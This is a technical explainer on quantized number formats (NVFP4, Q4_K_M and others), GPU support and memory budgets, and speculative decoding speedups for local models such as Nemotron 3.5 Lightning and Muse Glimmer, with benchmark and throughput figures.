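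MXFP4, an older open standard, has the same fifteen values but uses blocks of 32, and its scales can only be powers of two. It uses just 4.25 bits per number but rounds more coarsely. In the example, the scale would have to be 0.5, so 2.25 would become 2 and the average error would rise to about 0.108. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an explainer from Nvidia's research division, cites a comparison in which a model using MXFP4 needed 36% more training text to match one using NVFP4.

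### FP8 and Q4_K_M

FP8 gives each number eight bits, which leaves much smaller gaps between the available values than NVFP4 does, but it takes up about 1.8 times as much memory. When Nvidia converted DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from FP8 to NVFP4, its scores on the main language tests fell by 1% or less.

Q4_K_M is a popular four-bit format for llama.cpp. It mostly uses blocks of 32 numbers and spaces its 16 values evenly across each block's range, whereas NVFP4's values are closer together near zero. Each block has a six-bit scale and a six-bit offset, and each group of eight blocks shares two more 16-bit numbers, so the total is also 4.5 bits per number. The "M" stands for medium, a mix that gives some of the more sensitive matrices about 6.6 bits per number, so the average for a whole model is usually a little under 4.9.

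Q4_K_M needs no special hardware, so it runs on old graphics cards, Macs and ordinary processors. Users can choose NVFP4 and still use llama.cpp, which runs TNG Technology Consulting's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B-NVFP4-GGUF*, a version of Lightning with NVFP4 parameters.

### Which graphics cards calculate in four bits

Nvidia chips from the Blackwell generation onward can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. These include the RTX 50 cards, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, the DGX Spark and the DGX Station. The previous generation, Ada for gaming cards (RTX 40) and Hopper for data centres, can multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers but not 4-bit ones. Ampere (RTX 30) can only multiply floating-point numbers of 16 bits or more.

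Older chips can still run four-bit models if the software expands each parameter to 16 bits just before the multiplication. The model then takes up as little memory as it would on a Blackwell card. It also generates text faster, because the chip reads the compressed parameters from memory. But the arithmetic is no faster, so the chip processes long prompts at close to the same speed as before.

A Blackwell card calculates in four bits only when both the parameters and the activations, the intermediate results the model computes as it runs, are in four bits. Engineers call this W4A4, for four-bit weights (another word for parameters) and four-bit activations. According to Nvidia's (2026) model card for Lightning, the experts in its NVFP4 file are W4A16, so their activations have 16 bits and the multiplication runs at 16-bit precision even on an RTX 5090. The model card lists Hopper and Ampere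 chips as supported too, but doesn't mention Ada.

For a single user, W4A16 is only a little slower than W4A4 because memory bandwidth is the main limit. W4A4 is more useful for long prompts, many simultaneous requests and video generation. Huang and colleagues put its maximum speed at four times that of 16-bit arithmetic, though rounding the activations before each multiplication reduces the gain. Nvidia's peak ratings for the DGX Spark and the RTX PRO 6000 are for 4-bit arithmetic, so a W4A16 model can't reach them.

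### What fits on a 32 GB card

After loading a model with exactly 30 billion parameters, all in one format, an RTX 5090 would have this much memory left:

| Format | Bits per parameter | Model size | Left of 32 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 60 GB | Doesn't fit |
| FP8 | 8 | 30 GB | 2 GB |
| Q4_K_M | About 4.9 | 18 GB | 14 GB |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 17 GB | 15 GB |
| Four bits without scales | 4 | 15 GB | 17 GB |

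Memory makers count a gigabyte as slightly more than a billion bytes, so a 32 GB card holds about 34.4 billion bytes. The display and the program that runs the model use some of that, so 32 billion bytes is a sensible figure for planning. An FP8 model would load but leave very little memory for the KV cache.

The amount of cache a long text needs varies widely between models. Morishige found that a DGX Spark had room for 18.4 million tokens of cache with Lightning, 4.8 million with Muse Glimmer and 0.76 million with Gemma4-31B. Those figures imply that a 65,000-token text needs roughly 0.3 GB of cache with Lightning, 1.1 GB with Muse Glimmer and 7 GB with Gemma. Any one of these caches would fit on an RTX 5090 alongside a 17 GB model, but Gemma would run out of space at about twice that text length. Lightning's full million-token context would need about 5 GB.

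Lightning's KV cache is so small because only 6 of the model's 52 layers are attention layers, the only ones that store a cache. The model's file also specifies FP8 for the cache, which halves its size compared with 16 bits. An NVFP4 cache would be up to 50% smaller than an FP8 one, and Nvidia measured an accuracy loss of under 1%.

### Why Nemotron's four-bit file is 22 GB

Lightning's NVFP4 file is 21.58 GB instead of 15 GB partly because the model has more than 30 billion parameters. Nvidia lists the 16-bit version at 65.85 GB, which works out to almost 33 billion parameters at two bytes each.

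Some of those belong to a drafter for speculative decoding that comes with the model. When Morishige ran the model without speculative decoding, it took up only 18.9 GB. The remaining 2.7 GB of the file is most likely the drafter. If it is in 16 bits, it has about 1.3 billion parameters and the main model has about 31.6 billion. The file size then breaks down roughly as follows:

| Part of the file | Size |
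|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters at four bits | 15.0 GB |
| Another 1.6 billion at four bits | 0.8 GB |
| Block scales, at half a bit per parameter | 2.0 GB |
| Extra bits for parts in 8 or 16 bits | 1.1 GB |
| Drafter | 2.7 GB |
| Total | 21.6 GB |

Nvidia left the main matrices of the attention layers in 16 bits. It used FP8 for those of the Mamba layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing cache. These parts are small compared with the experts, so the extra precision adds little to the file size. In an experiment, storing the Mamba matrices in four bits as well shrank the file by only about 0.4 GB, to 21.19 GB.

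### How much accuracy is lost

Nvidia tested the 16-bit and NVFP4 versions of Lightning on 14 benchmarks. The NVFP4 version scored lower on nine and higher on five. The average drop was about 0.8 points, excluding one test that isn't scored in percent. The table shows seven of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 16-bit | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 81.94 | 81.62 |
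| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.44 | 75.57 |
| HLE | Very hard expert questions | 11.72 | 10.47 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 51.56 | 52.80 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | The same in more programming languages | 39.33 | 36.47 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | 24.58 | 23.46 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 52.00 | 49.19 |

Rounding is unlikely to have made the model better at fixing bugs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so the 1.24-point gain is about six tasks, which is well within chance. The drop on SWE-bench Multilingual may also be due to chance, because a later Nvidia test of the same type of conversion found a difference of only 0.13 points.

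The loss on long documents looks real. The four-bit version scored between 1.6 and 3.6 points lower on AA-LCR in all four before-and-after comparisons Nvidia has published, though two of them used unfinished versions of the model with more aggressive quantization. The cause could be the four-bit parameters, the FP8 cache or both, since Nvidia changed them together. This loss matters more than the tiny one on MMLU Pro for an agent that has to read a lot of text.

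Nvidia also tried to recover lost accuracy by training the model after quantization. Quantization-aware distillation trains the four-bit model to reproduce the 16-bit model's predictions, so its parameters adapt to the rounding. *Enable NVFP4 Inference for Nemotron with Quantization-Aware Distillation* (Nvidia, 2026) reports that this consistently brings NVFP4 models close to 16-bit accuracy. One unfinished version of Lightning kept a median of 96.3% of its 16-bit benchmark scores after aggressive quantization and 99.7% after distillation. Distillation did not change the file size.

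Distillation helped the finished model much less. Its median was 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for ordinary quantization. Nvidia stresses the improvement on agent tasks, and the Terminal-Bench score rose from 22.05 to 25.84. But the score on τ³-bench Banking, a customer-service test, fell from 9.48 to 7.84, and the AA-LCR score fell from 50.00 to 48.50. Distillation seems most useful when quantization is severe enough to do obvious damage.

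Quantization could also cancel the speed gain it provides if it made a model write longer answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on the two models, compares answer lengths for nine quantized versions at 4.8 to 4.9 bits per number. The average length changed by −1.2% to +2.3%, too little to matter. These figures are probably for the larger Super, because the tests include images, which Lightning can't process.

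Tests outside Nvidia gave broadly similar results. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running models on servers, found that NVFP4 stayed close to 16-bit accuracy on large models but gave more variable results on small ones. Most models that fit on a PC are small by that standard, so a result for a data-centre model such as DeepSeek-R1 may be too optimistic for them. Nota AI's *NVIDIA Blackwell* reports negligible accuracy loss on an RTX PRO 6000. Nota AI also reports up to twice the efficiency of an A100, an older data-centre card, but some of that gain may come from the newer chip rather than the format.

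There is less evidence on Q4_K_M. In October, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, a small conversational model based on Google's Gemma 4 E4B. *NVIDIA, 4GB VRAM에서 동작하는 대화형 에이전트용 소형 모델 Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, reports that the 16-bit version beat two similar models on 15 of 21 benchmarks. The four-bit version, which uses Q4_K_M, came first on only 11 and on none of the four multi-turn tool-use tests. A model can lose first place after a small drop in score, so the counts show that performance fell but not by how much.

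### Nemotron 3.5 Bolt: 74 billion parameters on a 24 GB card

On 15 October Nvidia released a much larger model with a similar name, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B. This MoE model has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. At NVFP4's 4.5 bits per parameter, it would need about 42 GB, too much even for an RTX 5090. Nvidia designed it to run in under 24 GB with a 128,000-token context by storing most of the experts at about two bits per parameter.

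The format Nvidia chose, llama.cpp's IQ2_XXS, encodes eight numbers at a time instead of rounding each one separately to two bits, which would leave only four possible values. Eight bits select one of 256 preset patterns of sizes, seven record the signs of the first seven numbers, and the eighth sign follows from those. With the scales included, the average is 2.06 bits per number. Unsloth's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt* lists NVFP4 for the Mamba layers and an 8-bit format for the output layer, which helps explain why the file is 23.6 GB instead of 19 GB.

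In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, Bartlett (2026) tested the model on a 24 GB card from 2020, for which Nvidia had published no settings or results. With a 16-bit cache and space reserved for the full context, the model used 22,266 of the card's 24,576 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a million bytes). The cache took only 1,024 MiB because just 8 of Bolt's 88 layers are attention layers. If all 88 were, the cache would have taken 11,264 MiB and the model would not have fitted.

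Bolt generated about 90 tokens per second after a short prompt and 82 with about 100,000 tokens already in the cache. An 8-bit cache saved 480 MiB but reduced the speed on the long text to 61 tokens per second. The processor had fewer bytes to read but had to convert the stored numbers back at every step, and the conversion probably took more time than the smaller reads saved. Bartlett measured each speed on the long text only once, though a 26% gap is unlikely to be chance.

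Bolt's accuracy is less certain than its speed. Nvidia made Bolt by shrinking a 120-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and then quantizing it. According to the technical report, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), shrinking the model reduced its average score on nine benchmarks from 57.58 to 54.74. Nvidia measured this drop before some further training and the two-bit quantization, so the scores don't measure the accuracy of the file that users download.

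Bartlett tested that file on sorting requests by what the user wants, a task taken from a personal agent program. Bolt tied with the 35-billion-parameter model used for comparison. The test had only 47 items and covered one narrow skill, so it doesn't show whether a large model at two bits is better than a smaller one at four.

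## How drafting several tokens at once takes the RTX 5090 past 200 tokens per second

If each pass through a dense four-bit 30B model produced only one token, an RTX 5090 could generate at most about 119 tokens per second. Speculative decoding gets past this limit by using a faster drafter to propose several tokens, which the model then checks in one pass. Checking the extra tokens adds little time, for the same reason that a dense model can serve several users at once with little loss of speed.

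### One round, step by step

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the method at Google. With three drafted tokens, a round works like this:

1. The drafter proposes the next three tokens.
2. The main model processes all three together, as it would part of a prompt. This produces its own probabilities for each of the three positions and for the position after them.
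3. The program compares the drafts with those probabilities from left to right. At the first draft that fails, it takes a replacement from the main model and throws away the later drafts, which assumed the wrong word. If all three pass, it takes a fourth token from the main model as well.

A round therefore yields between one and four tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the main model, helped by a drafter one-sixteenth its size, wrote a 38-token sentence about the Japanese stock market in only nine passes. Much of the sentence was easy to guess, including the word "index" after the name of a stock index.

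### Why the drafter doesn't change what the model writes

In the simplest case, greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. It keeps a drafted token only if the main model would have picked the same one, so the text is the same as it would be without drafting.

Most chat models pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the program needs a more complex rule for accepting drafted tokens. If the main model gives a drafted token at least as high a probability as the drafter did, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program keeps it with a probability equal to the main model's probability divided by the drafter's. After a rejection, the program picks a replacement at random from the tokens to which the main model gave a higher probability than the drafter did, weighting each token by the difference.

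Suppose that only three tokens can come next:

| Token | Drafter's probability | Main model's probability | Drafted and kept | Picked after a rejection | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 70% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| was | 20% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| has | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The drafter proposes "is" too often, so the program keeps only five in seven of those proposals, which means a rejection in 20% of rounds. The drafter's probabilities for "was" and "has" were each ten points too low, so each word replaces "is" in half of the rejections. The final probabilities then match the main model's exactly. The same calculation works for any drafter. A poor one causes more rejections, which slows the writing but can't make the text worse.

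This proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. Checking several tokens together can change the order of the calculations, and with it which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. cloudnathan5 found that drafting changed Muse Glimmer's greedy text, but only where the top two tokens had almost equal probabilities. vLLM's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reports that even identical greedy requests, with no change of method, produced answers of 70, 80 and 86 tokens.

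### How many tokens each pass yields

Let a be the probability that the program accepts a draft when it has accepted all the earlier ones, and let k be the number of drafts. Every round yields one token for certain. It yields a second if the first draft passes, which has probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. The average is 1 + a + a² + … + a^k, which simplifies to:

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

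With an 80% chance of acceptance and three drafts, that is (1 − 0.8⁴) ÷ 0.2, or about 2.95 tokens.

| Chance of acceptance | 3 drafts | 7 drafts | 15 drafts | Limit with endless drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 10.0 |

Long drafts are only worthwhile when the drafter is usually right. If each drafted token has a 60% chance of being accepted, drafting fifteen tokens instead of seven yields almost no extra output per pass. The formula assumes every drafted token is equally likely to be accepted, but real drafters often become less accurate further ahead.

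The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens per pass because drafting and checking add time. The time per token is the total drafting and checking time in a round divided by the number of tokens the round yields. When Leviathan and colleagues translated English to German with an 11-billion-parameter model, a 77-million-parameter drafter with a 75% acceptance rate made the model 3.4 times as fast. An 800-million-parameter drafter had a higher acceptance rate, 82%, but made the model only 1.7 times as fast because the drafter itself was slow.

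### MTP, DFlash and DSpark

The three drafters in Nvidia's August posts are different ways of making good guesses quickly.

Multi-token prediction (MTP) builds the drafter into the main model. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next four tokens at once, using four output heads on one shared body. The first head predicts the next token as usual, and the other three draft the tokens after it, reusing the body's computation. On code, a 7-billion-parameter model accepted an average of 2.5 of every 3 drafted tokens and generated text 3.0 times as fast. On ordinary text, it was 2.7 times as fast. Some later versions of MTP draft tokens one after another instead. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Nvidia added a separate pretraining stage for MTP and then another phase to make the drafts more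 accurate.

DFlash is a small, separate diffusion model for text that drafts a whole block of tokens in a single step. Its input is the last token the main model produced, followed by 15 blanks for it to fill (Chen, Liang and Liu, *DFlash*, 2026). Since 15 guesses take about as long as one, the drafter can use five layers without becoming too slow, while EAGLE-3, an earlier drafter that writes token by token, has one.

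A small model guessing from scratch would still be wrong too often, so DFlash takes intermediate results from five of the main model's layers, which already contain hints about the coming words, and feeds them into every layer of the drafter. The average speedup on Alibaba's Qwen3 models was 4.9 times with greedy decoding and 4.1 times with random sampling. A test version without these hints made the main model only two to three times as fast. Drafting takes up little of the total time: in a profile of DFlash serving 16 requests on a data-centre card, the drafter used 10.9% of the processor's time and the main model's checks used 83.3%, according to *DScale* (2026).

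DFlash's weakness is that it fills each blank without using its choices for the others. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of a reply that could begin "of course" or "no problem", which a parallel drafter may mix into "of problem". In the paper's chat tests, the chance that a DFlash token passed, given that all the earlier ones had, fell from 72% for the first token to 63% for the seventh. EAGLE-3 started at only 53% but rose to 74%, because it bases each guess on its earlier ones.

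DSpark, from Peking University and DeepSeek, combines the two approaches. A parallel drafter like DFlash first guesses the whole block, and then a very small component goes through it in order and adjusts each guess to fit the one before it. If it has just chosen "of", it makes "course" more likely and "problem" less likely. With seven drafted tokens, DSpark averaged 16% to 18% more tokens per pass than DFlash on three sizes of Qwen3. On the smallest, it averaged 5.6 for mathematics, 5.1 for code and 3.5 for chat.

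DSpark also estimates how likely each draft is to pass, so that a busy server can skip checking the doubtful ones. This matters less on a PC with one user, because the PC has spare computing capacity.

### What "over 200 tokens per second" requires

Nvidia gives no test settings for Muse Glimmer's speed on an RTX 5090, and its announcement mentions DFlash only once, as a feature llama.cpp supports. At the card's limit of 119 passes per second, reaching 200 tokens per second requires an average of at least 1.7 tokens per pass.

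Each round has to yield more tokens than that, because the processor also has to read the drafter. Muse Glimmer's DFlash drafter takes up 5 GB, according to LMSYS, which worked with Meta on the release. Reading 20 GB per round instead of 15 GB lowers the limit to about 90 rounds per second, so each round has to yield at least 2.2 tokens to reach 200 tokens per second.

Real software doesn't reach the memory limit either. Without drafting, LMSYS reached 63.9 tokens per second, or 15.6 milliseconds per pass. Reading the drafter adds 2.8 milliseconds, which allows about 54 rounds per second. At that rate, 200 tokens per second requires 3.7 tokens per round, and LMSYS's best result of 236.4 tokens per second requires about 4.4.

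Another LMSYS test supports this estimate. On an RTX PRO 6000, DFlash raised the speed of the uncompressed 16-bit model from 25.7 to 108.1 tokens per second. The same calculation gives 4.5 tokens per round. By the formula above, 4.4 tokens from a 16-token draft means each drafted token has about a 78% chance of passing. That rate is plausible for code and other predictable text, but LMSYS doesn't describe its prompts.

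Speed also depends on the model's number format. With the Q4_K_M version on the same RTX 5090, LMSYS got 72.6 tokens per second without drafting, faster than NVFP4's 63.9. With DFlash it got 140.7, far below NVFP4's 236.4.

LMSYS's results for eight simultaneous requests suggest why, since computing one token for each of eight requests is similar to checking eight tokens for one request. Computing the eight tokens took about 16.0 milliseconds with NVFP4, hardly longer than computing one. With Q4_K_M it took 34.8 milliseconds, compared with 13.8 for one. SGLang's software for Q4_K_M evidently handles groups of tokens poorly, which makes checking drafts slow.

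llama.cpp has its own software for these formats, and its results may differ from SGLang's. On an RTX PRO 6000, cloudnathan5's fastest llama.cpp setup with DFlash reached 116.7 tokens per second. Someone who follows Nvidia's pointer to llama.cpp may therefore see a speed well below 200. Nvidia's own figure most likely comes from an NVFP4 version running in other software.

### Speed depends on the task

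cloudnathan5 tested Muse Glimmer with DFlash on different types of task, using an RTX PRO 6000, which has the same memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090. Without drafting, the model generated 70.7 tokens per second for every task and length.

| Task | 256-token answers (tokens/s) | 1,024-token answers (tokens/s) | Speedup on longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended writing | 110.8 | 137.0 | 1.9 times |
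| Coding | 160.7 | 195.5 | 2.8 times |
| Agent tasks | 166.0 | 206.6 | 2.9 times |

Only the longer agent tasks passed 200 tokens per second. With the NVFP4 model and DFlash, the RTX 5090 was about 10% faster than the RTX PRO 6000 in LMSYS's tests. A similar advantage here would put the RTX 5090 at around 215 for longer coding answers and 150 for open-ended writing. Nvidia's figure is therefore realistic for coding and agent work, which Meta built the model for, but too high for ordinary conversation.

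Longer answers were generated faster in all three categories, probably because the text becomes easier to predict as an answer goes on. A program, for instance, keeps reusing the names it introduced at the beginning. The time needed to start a request can't explain the difference, since the speed without drafting didn't change with length.

Random sampling and long contexts could also lower the speed in everyday use. Meta recommends random sampling for Muse Glimmer, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it gives a smaller speedup than greedy decoding. A drafter can also become less accurate on long contexts if it hasn't trained on them. Chen and colleagues tested a DFlash drafter for Qwen3.5-27B that had trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens. On government reports, it yielded 4.53 tokens per pass with a 1,000-token context but only 2.09 with 32,000. A small amount of extra training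 on long texts raised the second figure to 3.56. For agents with long histories, the performance of Muse Glimmer's drafter on long contexts matters more than its speed on a short prompt.

Drafting also doesn't shorten the wait before an answer begins, because the main model still has to read the whole prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) reports that DFlash changed this wait by less than 100 milliseconds in Nvidia's tests of a small conversational model. Nvidia ships that model with DFlash on by default.

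### Qwen3.8-27B at 131 tokens per second

Nvidia's figure for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is lower but much better documented. Nvidia ran the Q4_K_M version in llama.cpp on an RTX 5090, with MTP drafting up to three tokens at a time. The prompts came from SPEED-Bench, a test set for speculative decoding that covers 11 categories of text, but Nvidia doesn't list which categories it used.

The model takes up about 16.5 GB in this format, so the card can make at most 109 passes per second. Reaching 131 tokens per second therefore requires an average of at least 1.2 tokens per pass, out of a possible four. The actual average was probably well above two, because llama.cpp usually falls far short of the memory-bandwidth limit on dense models.

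An earlier test gives a rough idea of the speed without drafting. In *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*, Hessling measured 52.1 tokens per second for the previous version of the model on an RTX 5090, also in llama.cpp. Nvidia's figure is 2.5 times that, but Hessling used a larger five-bit file, so drafting accounts for only part of the difference. Hessling had planned to use speculative decoding but gave up because every method failed to run on the card. By August, Nvidia had it working on the day the new model was released.

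The two tests used different drafters and probably different number formats and programs, so we can't conclude from 131 and "over 200" tokens per second that Muse Glimmer is faster than Qwen3.8-27B. In Q4_K_M, LMSYS reported 140.7 tokens per second for Muse Glimmer with drafting, only 7% above Nvidia's figure for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Three drafters for one model

Nemotron 3.5 Lightning comes with all three drafters, so they can be compared directly. In *I compared three types of speculative decoding*, Okuri (2026) tested each one for Classmethod on a DGX Spark, using four Python programming prompts. The model ran in vLLM with reasoning off, and every drafter proposed three tokens at a time.

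| Drafter | One request (tokens/s) | Speedup | Eight requests, total (tokens/s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.27 | – | 241.67 | – |
| DFlash | 95.48 | 1.17 times | 268.61 | 1.11 times |
| MTP | 111.36 | 1.37 times | 302.27 | 1.25 times |
| DSpark | 124.24 | 1.53 times | 354.56 | 1.47 times |

DSpark performed best at both loads. Nvidia recommends it for the DGX Spark and says MTP is best when a machine serves a medium to high number of requests. Eight requests may be below that range. Jetson AI Lab's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* also reports the best results with DSpark on Nvidia's small Jetson computers.

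The test probably understates DFlash's potential, because it limited DFlash to three guesses at a time, and DFlash's main advantage is that it can draft 15 in about the same time as three. Even so, DSpark was 30% faster with the same number of guesses, a bigger lead than in Cheng and colleagues' tests, where it produced 16% to 18% more tokens per pass. Nvidia trained its own drafters for Lightning, and its DSpark drafter may be better trained than its DFlash one. The single-user figures come from ten requests each, so small differences could be noise, but the gaps between the drafters are fairly large.

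Morishige, also at Classmethod, tested DSpark on the same model with greedy decoding and 256-token answers. It raised the single-user speed by a factor of 1.45, from 79.59 to 115.75 tokens per second. Drafting eight tokens instead of three lowered the speed to 93.54.

Draft length affected a dense model differently. When cloudnathan5 cut Muse Glimmer's DFlash drafts from 16 tokens to 4 on the RTX PRO 6000, speed fell from 97.9 to 89.6 tokens per second. Longer drafts helped there because a dense model reads the same parameters whether it checks 4 tokens or 16.

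### Why 3.3 tokens per pass gave only 1.45 times the speed

Morishige also ran Lightning and DSpark in SGLang, which records how many drafted tokens the model accepts. The median was 3.27 tokens per pass, out of a maximum of four. If drafting and checking took no extra time, the model should have been more than three times as fast.

The main cause of the shortfall is probably something vLLM and SGLang have in common, because SGLang reached almost the same speed, 113.89 tokens per second, with its own scheduler. Morishige attributes most of the shortfall to a scheduling limit in vLLM. When speculative decoding is on, vLLM displays a warning that it will process at most 2,032 tokens per step and that this may reduce performance. But the limit should hardly matter while the model is writing, since a single user with three draft tokens needs only four tokens per step, and eight users need 32.

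One such cause is that Lightning is an MoE model, so the three drafts and the token before them may need different experts, just as simultaneous requests do. If N is the number of selectable experts in a layer (128 in Lightning), m the number each token uses (six) and n the number of tokens, random selection would need this many different experts on average:

N × (1 − (1 − m/N)^n)

For four tokens in Lightning, that comes to about 22 experts per layer instead of six, nearly four times as much reading.

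Neighbouring tokens often need the same experts. Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured this for a Qwen3 model that also has 128 experts per layer. On average, the previous token had used 48% of a token's experts, compared with about 6% under random selection. Lan's figures imply that four tokens need roughly 2 to 2.6 times as many experts as one. If Lightning behaves similarly, it reads 12 to 15 experts per layer for four tokens.

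At 115.75 tokens per second, a round that yields 3.27 tokens takes about 28 milliseconds. Six of Lightning's 128 experts take up about 0.8 GB in four bits, and the DSpark drafter is 1.35 GB.

| Part of the round | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| A normal pass for one token | 12.6 ms |
| Reading the drafter | 5 ms |
| Reading the extra experts | 3 to 4.5 ms |
| Unexplained | 6 to 8 ms |
| Total | About 28 ms |

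By this estimate, the drafter takes at least as much time as the extra experts. At 1.35 GB, it is large compared with the roughly 2 GB that Lightning reads for each token, though it would be small compared with a dense 30B model. The unexplained part could include the fixed overhead of launching more kernels, or delays from software that reads the experts inefficiently.

The unexplained time could also be smaller than it looks, because Morishige measured the 3.27 tokens per pass on Japanese tasks, separately from the speed test. Nvidia reports 3.75 tokens per pass for the drafter with seven drafts on SPEED-Bench, which by the formula corresponds to only about 2.8 with three. If the speed test was closer to 2.8, a round took about 24 milliseconds and most of the unexplained time disappears.

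Better software can't easily remove the delay caused by reading extra experts. Grouping the tokens by expert lets the processor read each expert only once per pass, but Lan found that the kernels that do this moved data more slowly than the ones that handle each token separately. On an Nvidia gaming card and an Apple computer, grouping was faster only from five to eight tokens per pass, or not at all. On the Apple computer, drafting with a real drafter was no faster than normal writing on 33 of 37 prompts.

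Other results also show MoE models gaining less from drafts of the same quality. Chen and colleagues tested DFlash on a data-centre chip with two models that both averaged about eight tokens per pass. The dense Qwen3-8B became 5.1 times as fast on mathematics problems, and an MoE model with 3 billion active parameters 3.5 times as fast on programming problems. *MoE-Spec* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which checking a large set of alternative drafts used 54 of the 64 experts in each layer of a small MoE model.

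This overhead also explains why drafting eight tokens was slower than drafting three on the DGX Spark. Each extra token brings in more experts, and Lan measured that nine tokens need about 3.7 times as many as one. Later drafts are also less likely to be accepted, because all the earlier ones have to be accepted first.

Drafting therefore narrows the speed gap between dense and MoE models. On a DGX Spark, Lightning's lead over Muse Glimmer shrinks from 6.8 times to about 3.2 times, based on Morishige's figure of 115.75 tokens per second for Lightning and LMSYS's 36.4 for Muse Glimmer.

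## Nemotron 3.5 Lightning: design, speed and test results

Lightning generates text quickly and needs unusually little memory for long texts, largely because of a layout that Nvidia first used in Nemotron 3 Nano, a model of the same size from December 2025. Morishige compared the two models' configuration files and found the same number of layers and experts and the same vocabulary. The main difference was the context setting, which increased from 262,144 tokens in Nano to 1,048,576 in Lightning.

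Apart from the six attention layers, the model's 52 layers alternate between Mamba-2 and MoE, with 23 of each.

### One token's path through the layers

The model first looks up the token in a table and gets a row of 2,688 numbers. Each layer calculates another 2,688 numbers from that row and adds them to it. After the last layer, the model uses the row to predict the next token.

A Mamba-2 layer brings in information about the earlier text. It keeps a running summary of that text in a table of fixed size, the state, and updates it with every token:

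new state = α × old state + kᵀv

output = q × new state

The layer computes α, k, v and q from the current token. It multiplies k by v to get a table the same size as the state, then adds that table to the state. The row q determines what the layer reads from the state. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes older text fade. If α were always 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about 0.5% after 50 more tokens. At 0.999, that would take about 5,300 tokens.

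A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer processes each token independently. A router scores the layer's 128 experts and sends the 2,688 numbers representing the token to the six highest-scoring ones. Each expert turns these into 1,856 numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero, squares the rest and converts the result back into 2,688 numbers. A shared expert also processes every token.

The six attention layers compare the current token directly with all the earlier ones. A fixed-size state can't preserve every detail of a long text, so these layers help recover an exact name or line of code. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the row into 131,072 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

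*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's technical report on the earlier model, lists the dimensions of all these parts. They are enough to work out where the parameters are:

| Part | All parameters (billions) | Used for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 29.38 | 1.38 |
| Shared experts | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Mamba-2 layers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Attention layers | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Token table and output matrix | 0.70 | 0.35 |
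| Total | 31.57 | 3.22 |

The totals match the 31.6 billion and 3.2 billion parameters that Nvidia published for Nano. Nvidia lists two shared experts per layer for Nano, while Morishige found one in Lightning's configuration file. The totals match only if each layer has two shared experts of ordinary size or one of double size, so Nvidia and Morishige are probably describing the same thing.

The selectable experts make up 93% of the model but only 43% of the parameters it uses for a token. The other parameters also take more space each, because Nvidia stores the Mamba-2 matrices in 8 bits and the attention matrices in 16. For each token, the processor reads about 2.4 GB of parameters and moves another 0.1 GB to read and update the Mamba states, which limits a DGX Spark to about 109 tokens per second. Morishige's 79.59 tokens per second without drafting is 73% of this limit, so the software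 wastes less time than estimated from the file's average number of bits per parameter.

### Memory for a million tokens

Only the six attention layers add to the KV cache. Each has 32 heads, which compare tokens in different ways but share two sets of keys and values. Each key and each value contains 128 numbers, so the six layers store 3,072 numbers per token (6 × 2 × 2 × 128), or about 3 KB in FP8. The cache for a full context of 1,048,576 tokens therefore takes about 3.2 GB.

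A Mamba-2 layer's state has 524,288 numbers, however long the text is. Nvidia stores each number in 32 bits when it tests Lightning, so the states of the 23 layers total about 48 MB. Replacing these layers with attention layers would save memory only for texts under 4,096 tokens. At a million tokens, it would add over 12 GB.

This is why a DGX Spark has room for 18.4 million tokens of cache with Lightning but only 4.8 million with Muse Glimmer and 0.76 million with Gemma4-31B. Morishige allowed vLLM to use 85% of the machine's memory in these tests. The machine had room for 2.1 million tokens with Qwen3.6-27B and 18.3 million with Nemotron 3 Nano, as expected from Nano's layout.

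Lightning's 18.4 million tokens are enough for 17 full-length contexts at once and would take up about 57 GB by the calculation above. The actual space was probably larger, because vLLM also has to store Mamba states there. That would explain why dividing the whole space gives about 5 GB per full context rather than 3.2 GB.

Capacity also depends on the program. Morishige found room for only 5.4 million tokens in SGLang with a drafter loaded, because SGLang sets aside a separate 16-bit cache for the drafter.

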